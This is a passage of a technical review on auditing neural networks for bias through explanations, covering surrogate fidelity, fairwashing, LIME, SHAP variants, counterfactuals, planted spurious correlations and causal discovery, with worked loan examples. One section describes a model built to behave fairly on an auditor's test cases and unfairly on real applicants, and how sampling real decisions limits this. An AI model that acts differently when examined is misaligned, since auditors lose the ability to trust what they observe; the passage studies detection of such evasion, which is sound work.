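Two other studies looked at feature attributions instead of surrogates for the whole model. In *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022), Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues tested six methods on data about credit, school performance and reoffending. They measured fidelity by adding noise to the features that an explanation ranked as unimportant and recording how much the model's output changed. Fidelity differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of data, model and method. Across all their measures of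 quality, 18.5% of 162 combinations showed a significant difference.

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on five language models, which found significant differences between male and female inputs in 72.4% of 5,040 combinations. The two percentages are not comparable, because Dhaini and colleagues compared the scores of many individual inputs. Each of Dai and colleagues' tests compared five averages with five others, so it could detect only large and consistent differences. The 54.8% of Dhaini and colleagues' combinations that showed a difference of at least a fifth of a standard deviation is a better guide.

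Some of their data consisted of sentence pairs that differed only in gendered words, such as "he" and "she". Differences in explanation quality were just as common when they trained models only on these balanced pairs, so biased training data cannot be the whole cause. However, the models' task on these pairs was to identify the gender, which gives gender far more influence than it should have in a loan decision.

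### Many surrogates can fit equally well

The bound also limits how much two surrogates can differ from each other. If the network's disparity is 20 points and a surrogate agrees with it on 95% of each group, the surrogate's disparity can be anything from 10 to 30 points. Two analysts could therefore publish disparities of 10 and 30 points using surrogates with the same fidelity.

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026) measured this kind of variation in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*. They trained networks on US census data, copied each one by querying it, and made thousands of slight variations of each copy. The copies were themselves neural networks, so the results are only indirect evidence about readable surrogates. These are the results for the variations closest to the copies.

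| Task | Agreement with the original network | People on whom at least one variation differs from the copy | Largest share of people on whom any single variation differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone has a job | about 95% | 28–65% | 4–5% |
| Whether someone has stayed in the same home for a year | close to 100% | 40–100% | close to 0% |

With thousands of variations, almost anyone near the threshold will get a different decision from at least one, so the third column is less alarming than it looks. It still matters to someone who wants to know why the network refused her. Group disparities depend more on the last column, because a single surrogate has to change many decisions to change an approval rate much. Consistent with this, Baltz and colleagues found that measures of fairness between white and Black people varied noticeably for the employment task and for a third task, predicting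 income, but little for the housing task.

An organisation can also produce a surrogate that looks fairer than its network on purpose, which researchers call fairwashing.

A bank should therefore report results from a range of surrogates instead of just one. It could fit many surrogates, varying the sample of applications, the type of model and the limit on size, and keep all those whose fidelity in each group is within, say, one point of the best. It would then publish the lowest and highest disparity among them. Where the bank can compute the network's real disparity, it should discard surrogates that don't reproduce it and report how much the remaining explanations differ. If postcode accounts for most of the gap in some surrogates and income does in others, the network's outputs on those applications are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

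The bank does not need to find every good surrogate. *Efficient Exploration of the Rashomon Set of Rule Set Models* (2024) studied sets of readable rules that predict reoffending almost equally well in the COMPAS data. A sample of these rule sets was enough to estimate reliably how fairness varied across all of them. The rule sets were outcome models, but sampling should also work for surrogates.

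### Can an explanation based on outputs certify a fair process?

Even if every surrogate in the range looked fair, an auditor might hesitate to certify the network. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that no explanation based only on inputs and outputs can justify a certificate. They call a model's process fair if people who are alike in every feature relevant to the task receive the same distribution of explanations, whatever their protected group. With E(X) for the explanation and X_rel for the relevant features:

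P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = 0) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = 1), for every x

Popoola and Sheppard argue that, for any such explanation method, some fair model and some unfair one receive identical explanations. Their proof uses a model that behaves like the fair one on every case the auditor examines and like the unfair one on real applicants. The auditor's method receives the fair model's outputs, so it produces the fair model's explanation. Popoola and Sheppard conclude that better algorithms cannot solve the problem and that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable" of certifying a fair process.

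The proof depends on the auditor's cases being different from the real ones. This is a realistic worry, because many explanation methods query invented cases, including combinations of features that no real applicant has. But an auditor can also draw cases at random from the decisions the bank has issued and check whether the model under examination gives the same results. If all 3,000 decisions drawn from a group match, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than 0.1% of that group's decisions would fail to match. If both groups give this result, the bound limits the error in the disparity to 0.2 percentage points. This leaves little room for a model that behaves one way in tests and another way in use, though it doesn't prove that the model is fair. The check covers only the period that the auditor sampled and requires access to the bank's real records.

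Querying the network on more inputs also narrows the gap. When there are few possible inputs, as in Ozaki and colleagues' test of language models, an auditor can check them all and find every difference between the simple model and the network. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes methods that require g(x) = f(x) for every input in the domain of interest, not just a sample. If such a method succeeds, e₀ and e₁ are both zero. But testing every input one at a time soon becomes impractical, since a form with only 30 yes-or-no questions can be filled in more than a billion ways.

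An auditor can still learn something about the disparity from a partial search. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) trained a small language model to imitate HateBERT, a model that detects abusive language. The small model's estimate of the disparity came close to the real one only after roughly 500 to 750 queries.

Popoola and Sheppard also make the stronger claim that even unlimited data would not help, because each person belongs to only one protected group and nobody can observe what would have happened to them in another. The network doesn't have this limit, because the bank can change the inputs to f and see how the output changes. The bank needs causal assumptions only to work out which inputs, such as postcode, would have been different if the applicant had belonged to another ethnic group.

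Their definition also doesn't allow for unfairness hidden inside a network when the auditor knows all its outputs. Two networks that give the same output for every possible input would receive the same explanations from any method that uses only outputs, so the definition would count them as equally fair. Anyone who thinks one of them could still reach those outputs unfairly needs a definition that refers to the network's internal workings. The proposition is therefore a sound warning against certifying a model on unrepresentative test cases, but it doesn't rule out every audit based on outputs.

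### Replacing the network

Rudin goes further, arguing that a surrogate should replace the network if it is good enough to trust, and otherwise should not be used as an explanation. An explanation that agrees with the network 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and a person who receives one cannot tell whether it is wrong in her case. If the explanation were always right, it would compute the same thing as the network, and nobody would need the network.

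*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) supports this with the Rashomon effect. When many models predict about equally well, some of them are likely to be simple, so the paper recommends readable models by default for many high-stakes decisions. It adds that analysts can now search the set of good models for a fairer one that is just as accurate. Such a search would answer the financial regulators' question about what else a lender could have built.

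Whether a simple model should replace the network depends on how much less accurate it is. In Eshbaugh's insurance example, the linear outcome model predicted real costs less accurately than the network but more accurately than the linear surrogate. An organisation that wants a readable model should therefore usually train one on real outcomes instead of using its surrogate, which contains the network's errors as well as errors from the approximation.

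A compromise is to let a readable model decide some cases and send the rest to the network. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) found that such hybrids tend to create a new inequality, because some groups get readable decisions more often than others. In several experiments, the readable model decided nearly every case from one demographic group, and the black box decided nearly every case from another.

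Some people also need an explanation of the old network even if the bank replaces it with a readable model. An applicant whom the network refused last year wants to know about that decision, and a court may have to judge a model that the bank has since retired.

Philosophers of science offer a reason to think that an imperfect surrogate could still explain the network. Scientists regularly explain things with models they know to be false. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another, yet it helps explain why squeezing a gas into half the space roughly doubles its pressure. The explanation works despite these false assumptions because the molecules' size and attraction to one another make little difference to the pressure of a thin gas. On this view, a surrogate doesn't have to match the network everywhere, and Rudin's choice between a perfect copy and a useless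 one is too stark.

A surrogate can explain a network's bias only if its errors are irrelevant to the question being asked. Physicists know that the ideal gas law fails at high pressure, and they can say roughly by how much. A bank seldom knows this much about a surrogate for its network unless it has measured the errors. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) advises analysts to flag the regions where a surrogate of the whole model is unreliable. It also warns that more faithful surrogates are often harder to understand, so an analyst may have to choose which errors to tolerate.

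How closely the simple model must match the network depends on who needs the explanation. An auditor who wants to know why approval rates differ can accept many errors about individuals if the mean error is the same in both groups, but the 95% faithful surrogate that was wrong about half the minority would be useless. The auditor also has to check separately whether the two models give the features similar weight. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which tested open language models as stand-ins for closed ones, found that two models could make matching predictions while weighting the features differently. A refused applicant needs a closer match, but on far fewer inputs, because g has to agree with f only on her application and every change she might realistically make to it.

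## What do other explanations of trained networks show about bias?

A refused applicant needs a simple model that matches the network around her own application, however badly it fits elsewhere. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which builds such a model for any classifier. It makes many altered copies of her application, for instance with a higher income or another district, and runs the network on each copy, z. It then fits a linear model, g, by minimising

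Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The weight π(z) is largest for the copies most like the original, and Ω(g) is a penalty for using many features. The result is one number per feature, which estimates how the score responds to that feature near this applicant. Because the copies are random, a second run can give different numbers. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warns against overlooking this source of uncertainty.

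The network from earlier gives applicants from one district a score of 0.5 and everyone else 0.8. If an analyst adds ethnic group to the data as a column that the network does not use, LIME gives the district a weight of −0.3 and ethnic group a weight of 0. Ethnic group still gets a weight of 0 if the analyst leaves the district out of g, because LIME usually varies each feature independently, which makes ethnic group unrelated to district in the altered copies. With the district left out, the global surrogate gave ethnic group a weight of 0.15, because it was fitted to real applicants. LIME can therefore hide a proxy that a cruder method reveals.

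### Shapley values

SHAP, the method of *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), divides the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among the features. It borrows the rule for doing so from game theory, where Shapley values share out a payoff among players. Start with the average score, reveal the applicant's features one at a time, and record how much each one changes the expected score. Then average each feature's contribution over every possible order:

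φ_i = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, and v(S) is the expected score for someone who knows only the features in S. With two features, the formula reduces to

φ₁ = ½ [v({1}) − v(∅)] + ½ [v({1, 2}) − v({2})]

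To calculate v(S), the analyst has to assume a distribution for the unknown features. Interventional SHAP draws their values from the whole population, while conditional SHAP draws them only from people with the same known feature values. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, note that practitioners mainly use the interventional version, which is much easier to estimate.

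The choice of rule can determine whether ethnic group appears in the explanation. For example, an applicant from group A = 0 who lives in the penalised district scores 0.5. If the two groups are equally large, 45% of applicants live in that district and the average score is 0.665, so SHAP has to account for a shortfall of 0.165. Three of the four expected scores are the same under both rules: v(∅) = 0.665, v({district}) = 0.5 and v({group, district}) = 0.5. The rules differ only on v({group}), the expected score when only the applicant's ethnic group is known.

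- Interventional SHAP assumes a 45% chance that she lives in the district, so v({group}) = 0.665. Ethnic group gets ½ (0.665 − 0.665) + ½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.
- Conditional SHAP uses the 70% rate for her own group, so v({group}) = 0.59. Ethnic group gets ½ (0.59 − 0.665) + ½ (0.5 − 0.5) = −0.0375.

Conditional SHAP thus attributes 23% of the shortfall to a feature that the network never reads.

Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, proposed a third rule, which uses a causal diagram of the real world:

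v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

If ethnic group affects where people live, for example because landlords discriminate, then setting the group changes the chance of living in the district. Ethnic group again gets −0.0375, all of which the method labels an indirect effect. If ethnic group and district are correlated only because they share a cause, setting the group doesn't change the chance of living in the district, and ethnic group gets 0. Conditional SHAP gives −0.0375 in both cases because it uses correlations, which don't distinguish the two diagrams.

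An asymmetric version always reveals causes before their effects, so it gives a cause full credit for what it does through other features.

| Rule | Ethnic group | District | Part of the 0.15 gap between groups credited to ethnic group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | −0.165 | 0 |
| Conditional | −0.0375 | −0.1275 | 0.075 |
| Causal, if group affects district | −0.0375 | −0.1275 | 0.075 |
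| Causal, if both share a cause | 0 | −0.165 | 0 |
| Asymmetric causal, if group affects district | −0.075 | −0.09 | 0.15 |

The name "interventional" is unfortunate because the method intervenes on the network's inputs, not on anything in the world. The method's defenders argue that this is right when the aim is to explain the algorithm. Heskes and colleagues reply that it leaves out root causes, which people usually want to know. In one of their examples, a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature. Interventional SHAP gives the same explanation for a 13-degree day in autumn and in winter, although 13 degrees is cold for autumn and warm for winter.

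Both sides have a point, because they answer different questions. The interventional value of zero correctly describes how f computes the score. The causal values also depend on how applicants came to have their inputs, so they can be wrong if the causal diagram is wrong. The asymmetric values are particularly sensitive to the diagram. Heskes and colleagues describe a network whose output depends on whether two independent inputs differ. Each input gets a Shapley value of 1/4 when the output is 1. Adding an arrow of zero strength from one input to the other changes the asymmetric values to 0 and 1/2.

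A network can be biased even if a protected attribute has an interventional score of zero, just as it can when the attribute has zero weight in a surrogate. *FairLint-DL* (2026) describes a tool that trains a network on the Adult census data, a standard test set for predicting income. Race had a SHAP importance of only 0.010 in that network, yet one racial group received favourable predictions at 56% of the other group's rate. The paper suggests that proxies for race caused the gap.

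An auditor can uncover a proxy by comparing each feature's interventional SHAP values between groups. In the loan example, the district's attribution is −0.165 for people who live there and +0.135 for everyone else. It averages −0.075 in group A = 0 and +0.075 in group A = 1, and the difference of 0.15 is the whole gap in scores. Each person's SHAP values sum to the difference between their score and the average, so the differences in average attributions between groups, summed over all features, always equal the gap in average scores. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) formally tests whether attributions are statistically related to the protected attribute. LIME can also provide the attributions, but *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) found SHAP more stable for this purpose. The test identifies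 which features the disparity comes from, but it doesn't determine whether the bank was entitled to use them.

### Gradients, counterfactuals and concepts

The gradient of a score is the rate at which it changes as each input increases slightly and the others stay fixed. For an image classifier, software computes it for every pixel and displays the result as a heat map, called a saliency map. SmoothGrad averages the gradients over noisy copies of the image. Integrated Gradients adds them up along a straight line from a baseline, b, such as a black image, to the real one:

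φ_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂_j f(b + α(x − b)) dα

In the loan example, the gradient for ethnic group is zero, as with LIME. The gradient for the district isn't much use either, since it describes the effect of a tiny move from "no" towards "yes", and the only possible answers are "no" and "yes". On a photograph, a saliency map can mark a face without showing whether the network responded to its expression or its skin colour.

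A counterfactual explanation is a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision. If the bank approves scores of at least 0.6, one such explanation for the applicant above is "had you lived in another district, you would have got the loan". Changing only her ethnic group has no effect. The proxy, her district, appears in the explanation, but only a reader who knows how the two groups are distributed across the city will recognise it as a proxy. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (2025) contains a theorem to this effect for explanations that combine a model with background knowledge. If the background knowledge does not mention the protected attribute, the analyst will find no proxies.

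*Counterfactual Fair Opportunity* (2023) finds possible proxies for gender by using a second model that predicts gender from the other features. The method takes people whom the main model rejected, generates changes that would get them accepted, and checks whether those changes also flip the predicted gender. Features that tend to change when the prediction flips are candidate proxies. An auditor still has to investigate a flip, because a genuine qualification that more men than women have would also produce one. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection* (2023) likewise uses counterfactuals to look for bias in models that do not receive the protected attribute.

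A more direct approach is to change the suspected proxies and see which decisions change. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) did this after finding that attribution size did not identify the decisions that bias had altered. Someone first has to sort the features into proxies and legitimate qualifications, which is often what an employer and a rejected candidate disagree about.

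Concept-based methods explain a network in terms of concepts that people can name, rather than pixels. The best known is TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors). An analyst collects images that show a concept, such as stripes, and others that do not. TCAV finds the direction that separates the network's internal activations on the two sets, then calculates how often a small step in that direction would raise the score for a given class. An auditor could define ethnic group as a concept this way. However, if the example applications also differ by district, the direction will mix ethnic group with district, and a high TCAV score will not show which one the network uses. TCAV also can't detect the network's use of a concept that nobody tested.

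### Can these methods find a flaw that researchers planted?

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built networks with known flaws to see whether explanations would reveal them. For one network, they pasted a hospital tag onto every training X-ray of a prepubescent child's hand, so that the network would learn to judge bone age by the tag. They counted a network as flawed if adding the tag to other images switched more than 85% of its predictions to the tagged class, and as clean only if it switched less than 10%. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, and also planted two other signals, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background.

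They then compared saliency maps from four gradient-based methods, using a measure of visual similarity on which identical images score 1. They call scores of 0.2 to 0.4 weak, 0.5 to 0.7 moderate and above 0.75 high. The table gives the range across the four methods for the hospital tag.

| Maps compared | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed network on a tagged image, and an ideal map that marks only the tag | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
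| Clean network on a tagged image, and the same ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Flawed and clean networks on an untagged image | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

The maps mark the tag whether or not the network relies on it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient map was closer to the ideal map of the tag for the clean network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). An auditor who saw either map would have suspected the tag, and would have been wrong about the clean network.

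The last row concerns an auditor who has no tagged images and doesn't know that the tag matters. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not alert her. Their figures are slightly more favorable than that, since for three of the four methods the two networks' maps were only weakly similar on the X-rays. But an auditor normally has one network and no unbiased version to compare it with. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, and TCAV failed to detect it even when the researchers tested for it.

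They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings of the flawed network.

| Explanation shown | Not warned about possible flaws | Warned |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
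| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

The explanations moved people from mild approval to indecision. Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the network.

A bias auditor usually falls between the two groups. She knows which protected attributes to worry about but not which feature is a proxy for them, and the proxy can be something as inconspicuous as a blurred background.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations contain more information than these results suggest. They argued that the similarity scores are hard to interpret, and showed that random noise in place of a saliency map could score above 0.96. In their own test, they replaced the human reader with a classifier. For each planted flaw, they trained 100 flawed and 100 clean networks on images of simple shapes, then trained the classifier to tell from a single explanation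 which kind of network it came from. On networks it had not seen, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time with saliency maps, 80% to 89% with influential training images and 71% to 74% with concepts, compared with 50% for guessing.

A classifier could detect the flaw from saliency maps even for images that did not contain it, provided they belonged to the affected class. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see the differences the classifier detected. They trained it on dozens of networks with the same flaw it had to find, so a bank with one network and an unknown proxy could not train such a classifier.

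Both studies used small image datasets and the methods available in 2022. In the 2026 audit by Liu and Yang, GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the planted flaws just by querying the models. Those models took patient records as input, not images, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that choosing one's own queries may work better than reading a standard explanation.

### When the methods disagree

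Practitioners often run several explanation methods on the same decision and get different answers. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had often encountered this problem. One of them described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

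The researchers then measured how much LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods disagreed. One of their networks used seven features, including race, to predict whether COMPAS would rate a defendant as high risk. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two rankings of the features were negatively correlated for some defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. The methods disagreed more when there were more features, and at least as much on neural networks as on logistic regression. On photographs, the rank correlation was 0.90 between LIME and SHAP but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad.

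Krishna and colleagues also showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and engineers and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do. An organisation that wants to look fair could exploit this by choosing whichever method ranks race as least important.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) defends the methods by arguing that many of them compute different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". In the loan example, interventional and conditional SHAP assign different values to ethnic group, and both are correct. The paper recommends checking that two methods explain the same output, with the same baseline and the same rule for unknown features, before treating a disagreement as a fault.

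LIME and SHAP differ in this way too, since a LIME weight is a slope and a SHAP value is a distance from the average. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) compared how the two respond when an analyst groups ages into bins. SHAP's value for age tended to change more where the model's output had changed more, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. The correlation for LIME was about 0.10. But LIME's results also varied 2.5 to 4.6 times as much between runs on the same case, and the paper could not separate the effect of the different definitions from this noise.

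Another response to the disagreement is to train the network so that different methods give similar explanations of it, as *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes. A bank would then have fewer conflicting explanations to account for, but methods that agree can still miss the same bias. In the loan example, LIME and interventional SHAP both give ethnic group no weight.

The answer can also change when the method stays the same and the bank retrains its model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, examined features that are correlated with one another, such as income and the ratio of debt to income. A model can get nearly the same information from either, and chance events in training determine which one it relies on more. They proved that no ranking of such features can do all of the following:

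- reflect each trained model
- stay the same when the model is retrained
- put every feature in a definite order

When two features are interchangeable, retraining reverses their ranking half the time. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had unstable rankings.

Caraker and colleagues conclude that SHAP audits for proxies are unreliable when features are correlated, as proxies are by definition. They recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models, which reduced reversals to below 1% but leaves interchangeable features tied. Whether a bank should do this depends on what it wants to explain. Caraker and colleagues acknowledge that SHAP is correct for each model, so an applicant refused by one network needs that network's values. An average over 25 networks, most of which the bank never used, explains little about her case. The average is much more useful to a bank that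 retrains every few months and wants to know whether its decisions will keep depending on postcode.

### What an attribution cannot settle

Suppose the bank has chosen one network and one method. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that an applicant whose income has a SHAP value of zero can't tell from that value whether a higher income would have helped her.

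If a network's only input is income, the SHAP value for income is the applicant's score minus the average score. When both are 0.6, the value is zero, whether a small increase in her income would raise the score sharply, lower it sharply or leave it unchanged. The same thing happens with more features, though it is harder to see. A flexible network can behave in any way near one applicant and still produce the same attribution if its behavior elsewhere compensates.

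The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the attributions add up to the score minus its average. Linear means that if the network simply adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. For any two ways in which a sufficiently flexible network might respond to a feature near the applicant, there are networks that respond in those two ways and have identical attributions. Any test that uses only the attribution therefore satisfies

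specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

In the worst case, that is no better than tossing a coin.

The theorem concerns features that take many values, but explanations can also go wrong for a yes-or-no feature, such as which of two ethnic groups an applicant belongs to. For example, suppose that this time the network does use ethnic group, and that applicants are spread evenly over four combinations.

| | District P | District Q |
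|---|---|---|
| A = 0 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| A = 1 | 0.65 | 0.50 |

With a threshold of 0.6, the bank refuses an applicant from group A = 0 in district P, who scores 0.55, but would have approved her if she had belonged to the other group. The average score is 0.625 overall, 0.675 for her group and 0.6 for her district. Interventional SHAP therefore gives ethnic group ½ (0.675 − 0.625) + ½ (0.55 − 0.6) = 0, because her group's advantage in the other district cancels its disadvantage in her own. So interventional SHAP can give a protected attribute a value of zero even when the model directly discriminates against the person receiving the explanation.

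Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because a worst case may not be typical. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. For 20 cases per dataset, they varied one feature at a time to measure how the network responded. They then tested how well attributions predicted whether raising the feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME, to which the theorem does not apply, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method did about as well as guessing.

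Their advice is to define the question precisely and then query the network until the answer is clear. In the table above, a single query is enough: change the group, keep the district, and the score rises from 0.55 to 0.65. For a continuous feature, they calculated how many random queries would reveal a network's sensitivity. If the output can't change faster than L times the input, the chance that n queries within a distance δ detect a change of size ε is

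1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the change 92% of the time. The number of queries needed grows quickly when the response depends on several features together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features. A bank can run that many queries on its own network.

### How much does one explanation reveal about the network?

Günther and colleagues extended the argument from attributions to explanations in general. They start with all the models the bank could plausibly be using that give the applicant the score she received. They call an explanation informative if discarding the models that are inconsistent with it leaves a less complex set. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

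| Explanation | Not informative if the model could be | Informative if |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function | slopes are limited and change slowly |
| SHAP (interventional) | a decision tree of any depth | the depth of the tree is limited |
| Some case with the opposite decision | a decision tree of any depth or any differentiable function | the depth of the tree is limited |
| The nearest case with the opposite decision | | the model is any of the above |

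The reason is easiest to see for gradients. If the score could change arbitrarily fast, its slope at one applicant would give no information about anyone else, even her closest neighbour. SHAP uses a much larger part of the data, but it also fails when trees can be deep enough. The last row is an exception because everyone closer to the applicant than the nearest case with the opposite decision gets the same decision as she did. Practical software searches for a nearby case of this kind, but the one it finds may not be the nearest.

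These results may be weaker in practice than in theory, because real networks are a narrower class than all differentiable functions. Günther and colleagues note that accurate image classifiers can have quite smooth responses, but they do not yet know how smooth a network has to be before an explanation of it becomes useful. They suggest that the bank could also state a region in which the explanation changes only slowly. An auditor can check a claim such as "The district lowers your score by 0.3, and does the same for everyone with an income within £5,000 of yours."

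One could object that an explanation of one decision need not reveal anything about others. Günther and colleagues answer that all explanation methods probe the network at other points, so the explanation should carry some information about them. For bias, the objection is stronger than their answer allows. Suppose the bank's software finds that changing only an applicant's ethnic group turns her refusal into an approval. For a sufficiently flexible model, this would not count as informative, because it is just some case with the opposite decision, but it still proves that the network treated her differently because of her ethnic group.

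## Does a feature drive the network's output or only go with it?

In the loan example, the network uses an applicant's district but not their ethnic group. The surrogate gave ethnic group a weight of 0.15 because its data left out the district. That weight correctly describes the gap in average scores, but it is wrong as a prediction of what changing the ethnic group in an application would do, because the network would give the same score.

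In *Explaining the Behavior of Black-Box Prediction Algorithms with Causal Learning*, Sani, Malinsky and Shpitser (2020) separate causes from correlations using the philosopher James Woodward's criterion that X helps explain Y if some intervention on X would change Y. A flagpole's height explains the length of its shadow but not the reverse, even though an observer could calculate either from the other.

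How an auditor can test whether a feature drives the output depends on what she can access. An outsider may have only a file of past outputs. A customer can usually submit new inputs as well, and the network's owner can also change its internal states while it runs.

### Looking for causes in recorded outputs

Sani and colleagues' method needs only the network's recorded outputs, which it explains with features that people can name, such as the shape of a bird's wing or fluid around a lung. An image network reads pixels, but changing one background pixel rarely affects the output, even when the background as a whole has a large effect. The auditor therefore lists features that people can name, and someone labels every image with them.

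The network's output is a fixed function of the pixels. Nothing can affect the output except through them, so no hidden confounder can distort the relationship. Hidden confounders become possible when an auditor replaces the pixels with a list of readable features. If lighting affects the output but she leaves it off her list, any listed feature that is more common in bright photographs will be correlated with the output. Lighting is then a hidden confounder, as the missing district was in the bank's surrogate. Causal versions of Shapley values have the same weakness. Sani and colleagues construct a case in which omitting one feature gives a second feature a value of zero, even though the second feature affects the output.

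They deal with this by using FCI (Fast Causal Inference), a standard algorithm that draws a causal diagram from data while allowing for hidden confounders. It works in three steps:

1. Draw an edge between every pair of variables, including the network's output.
2. Test whether each pair is statistically independent, first on its own, then among cases that are alike on one other variable, then on two, and so on. Remove the edge if any test finds independence.
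3. Add arrowheads to the remaining edges. The basic rule applies when two variables have no edge between them but both have an edge to a third. If they were independent without holding the third fixed, the third is not a cause of either.

The auditor also sets the algorithm to rule out the output as a cause of any feature, since a prediction doesn't change the photograph. The finished diagram can contain four kinds of result for a feature.

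| Edge | Meaning |
|---|---|
| feature → output | The feature is a cause of the output, perhaps through other features |
| feature ↔ output | The feature is not a cause, and something hidden affects both |
| feature ○→ output | The feature may be a cause, may share a hidden cause with the output, or both |
| no edge | The feature and the output are independent once certain other features are held fixed |

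FCI assumes that independence in the data reflects a missing edge, not two effects that cancel out. If a network penalised a group directly but favoured it equally through another feature, FCI could remove the edge between the group and the network's output, and a bias auditor could miss the penalty.

Sani and colleagues first tried the method on simulated images containing horizontal bars, vertical bars, circles and triangles. Circles and horizontal bars both made triangles more likely. The classifier's weights imply that it gave a positive output only when an image had both a horizontal and a vertical bar. They then left the horizontal bar off the list of features, as an auditor might if she hadn't thought of it.

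Triangles were correlated with the output because they often appeared alongside horizontal bars. FCI still correctly returned triangle ↔ output, which means that triangles are not a cause, and it correctly marked the vertical bar as a possible cause. FCI could rule out triangles because the data also included circles, which make triangles more likely. If triangles affected the output, circles would be correlated with it too, but they weren't.

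An auditor who suspects that a network uses ethnic group would need a variable that plays the same role as the circles by being associated with ethnic group but not with the score. Few banks' records contain one. If the file holds only ethnic group and score, FCI will return group ○→ score, which doesn't settle whether group drives the score or only goes with it. If the file also includes district and income, and the score depends on those two, FCI could find that group and score are independent among applicants with the same district and income, and remove the edge. But the auditor would have to think of including district, and the original difficulty was not knowing what to include.

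The two experiments on real images had no known right answer. In the first, Sani and colleagues trained a network to sort 3,538 photographs of birds into nine groups, such as gulls and sparrows, and it classified 87% of held-out photographs correctly. They condensed 312 yes-or-no labels into 26 features and ran FCI on 50 random resamples of the data. FCI most consistently identified wing shape, wing pattern and tail shape as causes or possible causes. LIME and SHAP highlighted the bird's body but could not separate wing shape from wing pattern, because both occupy the same pixels.

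For the second, they used 240 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. The network's accuracy was 75% on 55 held-out images. Over 100 resamples, the features consistently identified as causes or possible causes were infiltration, effusion (fluid around the lung) and atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue). The researchers call this reassuring because all three are relevant to pneumonia. However, they chose the healthy X-rays from those whose reports recorded no findings, so every feature on the list was absent from every healthy image. Any finding that is common in pneumonia would therefore be correlated with a moderately accurate network's output, whatever the network was responding to. A "possible cause" may also be only a feature with a hidden confounder.

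In *Explaining Model Behavior with Global Causal Analysis*, Robeer, Bex and colleagues applied the method to text and added checks that the original lacked. Their network classified 5,027 Reddit comments as positive, negative, neutral or ambiguous. Five of their 24 features concerned fairness, including the numbers of male and female words. Before drawing a diagram, they trained a random forest to predict the network's output from the features, to check whether the features held enough information to explain it. They scored the forest by F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 100% for perfect predictions. The forest scored 60% for positive comments using all the features, but with only the five fairness features it scored 1% for positive comments and 0% for negative ones.

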